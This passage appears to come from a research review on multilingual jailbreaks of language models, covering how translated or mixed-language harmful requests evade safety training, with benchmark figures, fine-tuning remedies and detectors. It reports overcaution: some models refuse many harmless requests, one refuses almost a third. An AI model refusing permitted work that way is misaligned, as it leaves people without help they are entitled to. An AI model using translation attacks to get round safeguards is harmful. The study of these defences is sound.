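Gaikwad suggests that the fall from the 79% reported for GPT-4 in 2023 is consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. The comparison is unfair because the 79% was measured on a different model, with four attempts allowed at each request.

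The 9.3% figure depends heavily on the judge. Gaikwad used Llama Guard 3 1B, a small classifier, which labelled 8% of the answers to HarmBench's standard requests unsafe in Bengali and 4% in Swahili. Atil and colleagues tested the same target model on requests from the same set, with GPT-4o as the judge, and got 54% and 45%. Their judge counts any direct response to a harmful request as unsafe, which may be too strict, and the two studies may also have used different translations. Both found a clear gap between English and the other languages, but its size could be from a few percentage points to nearly fifty.

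Newer open models vary just as much. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested several on 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages:

| Model | Original English requests | Translated variants | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
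| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Qwen3.5 was safe in nearly every language and refused few harmless requests. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS was about as safe but refused almost a third of the harmless requests. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, looked perfectly safe in English but had the highest rate of unsafe responses after translation, while Llama did worse in English. The translated variants also changed some of the original wording, so not all of these differences are due to language.

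### Safety training in more languages

The most direct remedy is to give a model safety training in more languages. Deng and colleagues tried this on a small scale in 2023. They had ChatGPT write 50 English examples, 30% of them harmful requests with explanations of why they were inappropriate, and translate them into nine languages. After ChatGPT was trained on all 500 examples, its average rate of unsafe responses to the translated MultiJail requests fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. With the role-play jailbreak added, the rate was still 60.00%, down from 80.92%.

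Safety training made the model less useful. As Deng and colleagues raised the share of safety examples in the training data from 0% to 100%, the model's safety score rose from 60% to 91%, but its accuracy on two tests of reasoning and common sense fell from 47% to 35%. They suggest that accuracy fell because the refusals in the training data were too brief and simple.

Neuwinger and colleagues worked with a much larger set of over a million prompts in 44 languages. Models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers first replace the harmful words with a labelled blank. In a harmless example, "Explain how to repair a bicycle" would become "Explain how to repair a ___", with the blank labelled as a vehicle. A model translates the sentence with the blank, then fills the blank in the target language, once with something harmful and once with something harmless. The harmless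 version is meant to keep the trained model from refusing every request with a suspicious form.

They trained four small models in two stages, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. These are the results before and after both stages:

| Model | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Score on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
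| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |

Attack success fell to 3% or less on every model. Olmo wrongly refused harmless requests more often, by 17 percentage points, while both versions of Apertus, a Swiss multilingual model, did so less often. The second stage was important for limiting these refusals, because after the first stage alone Llama refused 14.1% of harmless requests and Olmo 28.4%.

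Some of those refusals may have been reasonable. When human raters checked the requests, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. The loss of 7 to 16 points in mathematics is harder to justify. Neuwinger and colleagues think the general training data they added may have been of poor quality, in which case better data could prevent much of the loss.

These results are for prompts in one language at a time. The training might also help with mixed prompts, since the models improved nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in the 44 it included. They had evidently learned something more general than refusing in those languages. Sending the CSRT prompts to the models before and after training would be a simple test.

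The method could also produce mixed-language training examples with little change. It already separates the harmful phrase from the rest of the sentence, so it could leave one part in English and translate the other into Spanish or Yoruba. Each example would still have a harmless counterpart with the same mixture of languages, which would teach the model to respond to the meaning of a request rather than refuse every mixed-language prompt.

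### Detecting jailbreaks in any language

A detector can check prompts before they reach the model, which leaves the model unchanged. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, trained a small classifier on jailbreak and harmless prompts in English and ten low-resource languages. The training pulls the classifier's internal representations of jailbreak prompts together across languages and pushes them away from those of harmless prompts. The aim is for the classifier to judge prompts by their intent, regardless of language.

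The test used 60 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and their translations into the ten other languages, 660 prompts in total. The detector caught 97.3% of the jailbreaks (its recall), and 99.7% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks (its precision). That works out to nine missed jailbreaks and one false alarm, out of 330 jailbreaks and 330 harmless prompts.

General-purpose models caught slightly more jailbreaks but flagged many more harmless prompts. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5 missed one jailbreak and flagged about 30 harmless prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed none and flagged about 56.

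The detector also worked on languages it had not been trained on. Jiang and colleagues left each of the ten languages out of training in turn and tested the detector on it. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97.1%. The lowest score was 87.7%, for Burmese.

A false-alarm rate of one in 330 may still be too high for everyday use, since most real messages are harmless. If one message in 1,000 were a jailbreak attempt, the detector would raise about three false alarms for every attempt it caught. The false-alarm rate is also a rough estimate, because the 330 harmless prompts are versions of only 30 originals.

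Every test prompt was in a single language, so the scores don't measure how well the detector handles mixed-language prompts. The detector also learned from prompts designed to get around safety training, many of which have a recognisable form. A mixed-language prompt is often a plain harmful question with some words translated, and a classifier trained on elaborate jailbreaks might not flag the question even if it were entirely in English.

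Checking the answer instead of the prompt avoids that problem but can flag acceptable answers. Atil and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from one small Qwen model and tested it on five other models' answers to plain harmful requests. It caught 89% of the bad answers, but 45% of the answers it flagged were acceptable.

They also tried instructing the models to check their own answers. This cut GPT-4o's unsafe rate under the ready-made jailbreak prompt from 15% to 0.5% in English, but only from 82% to 25% in Bengali. On plain English requests, the same instruction raised the small Qwen model's unsafe rate from 11.5% to 27.5%.

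Researchers tested X-Guard and SpeechJBB's defensive instruction on mixed language, and both fell short of the best single-language results. The instruction also stopped speech models from carrying out most harmless requests.
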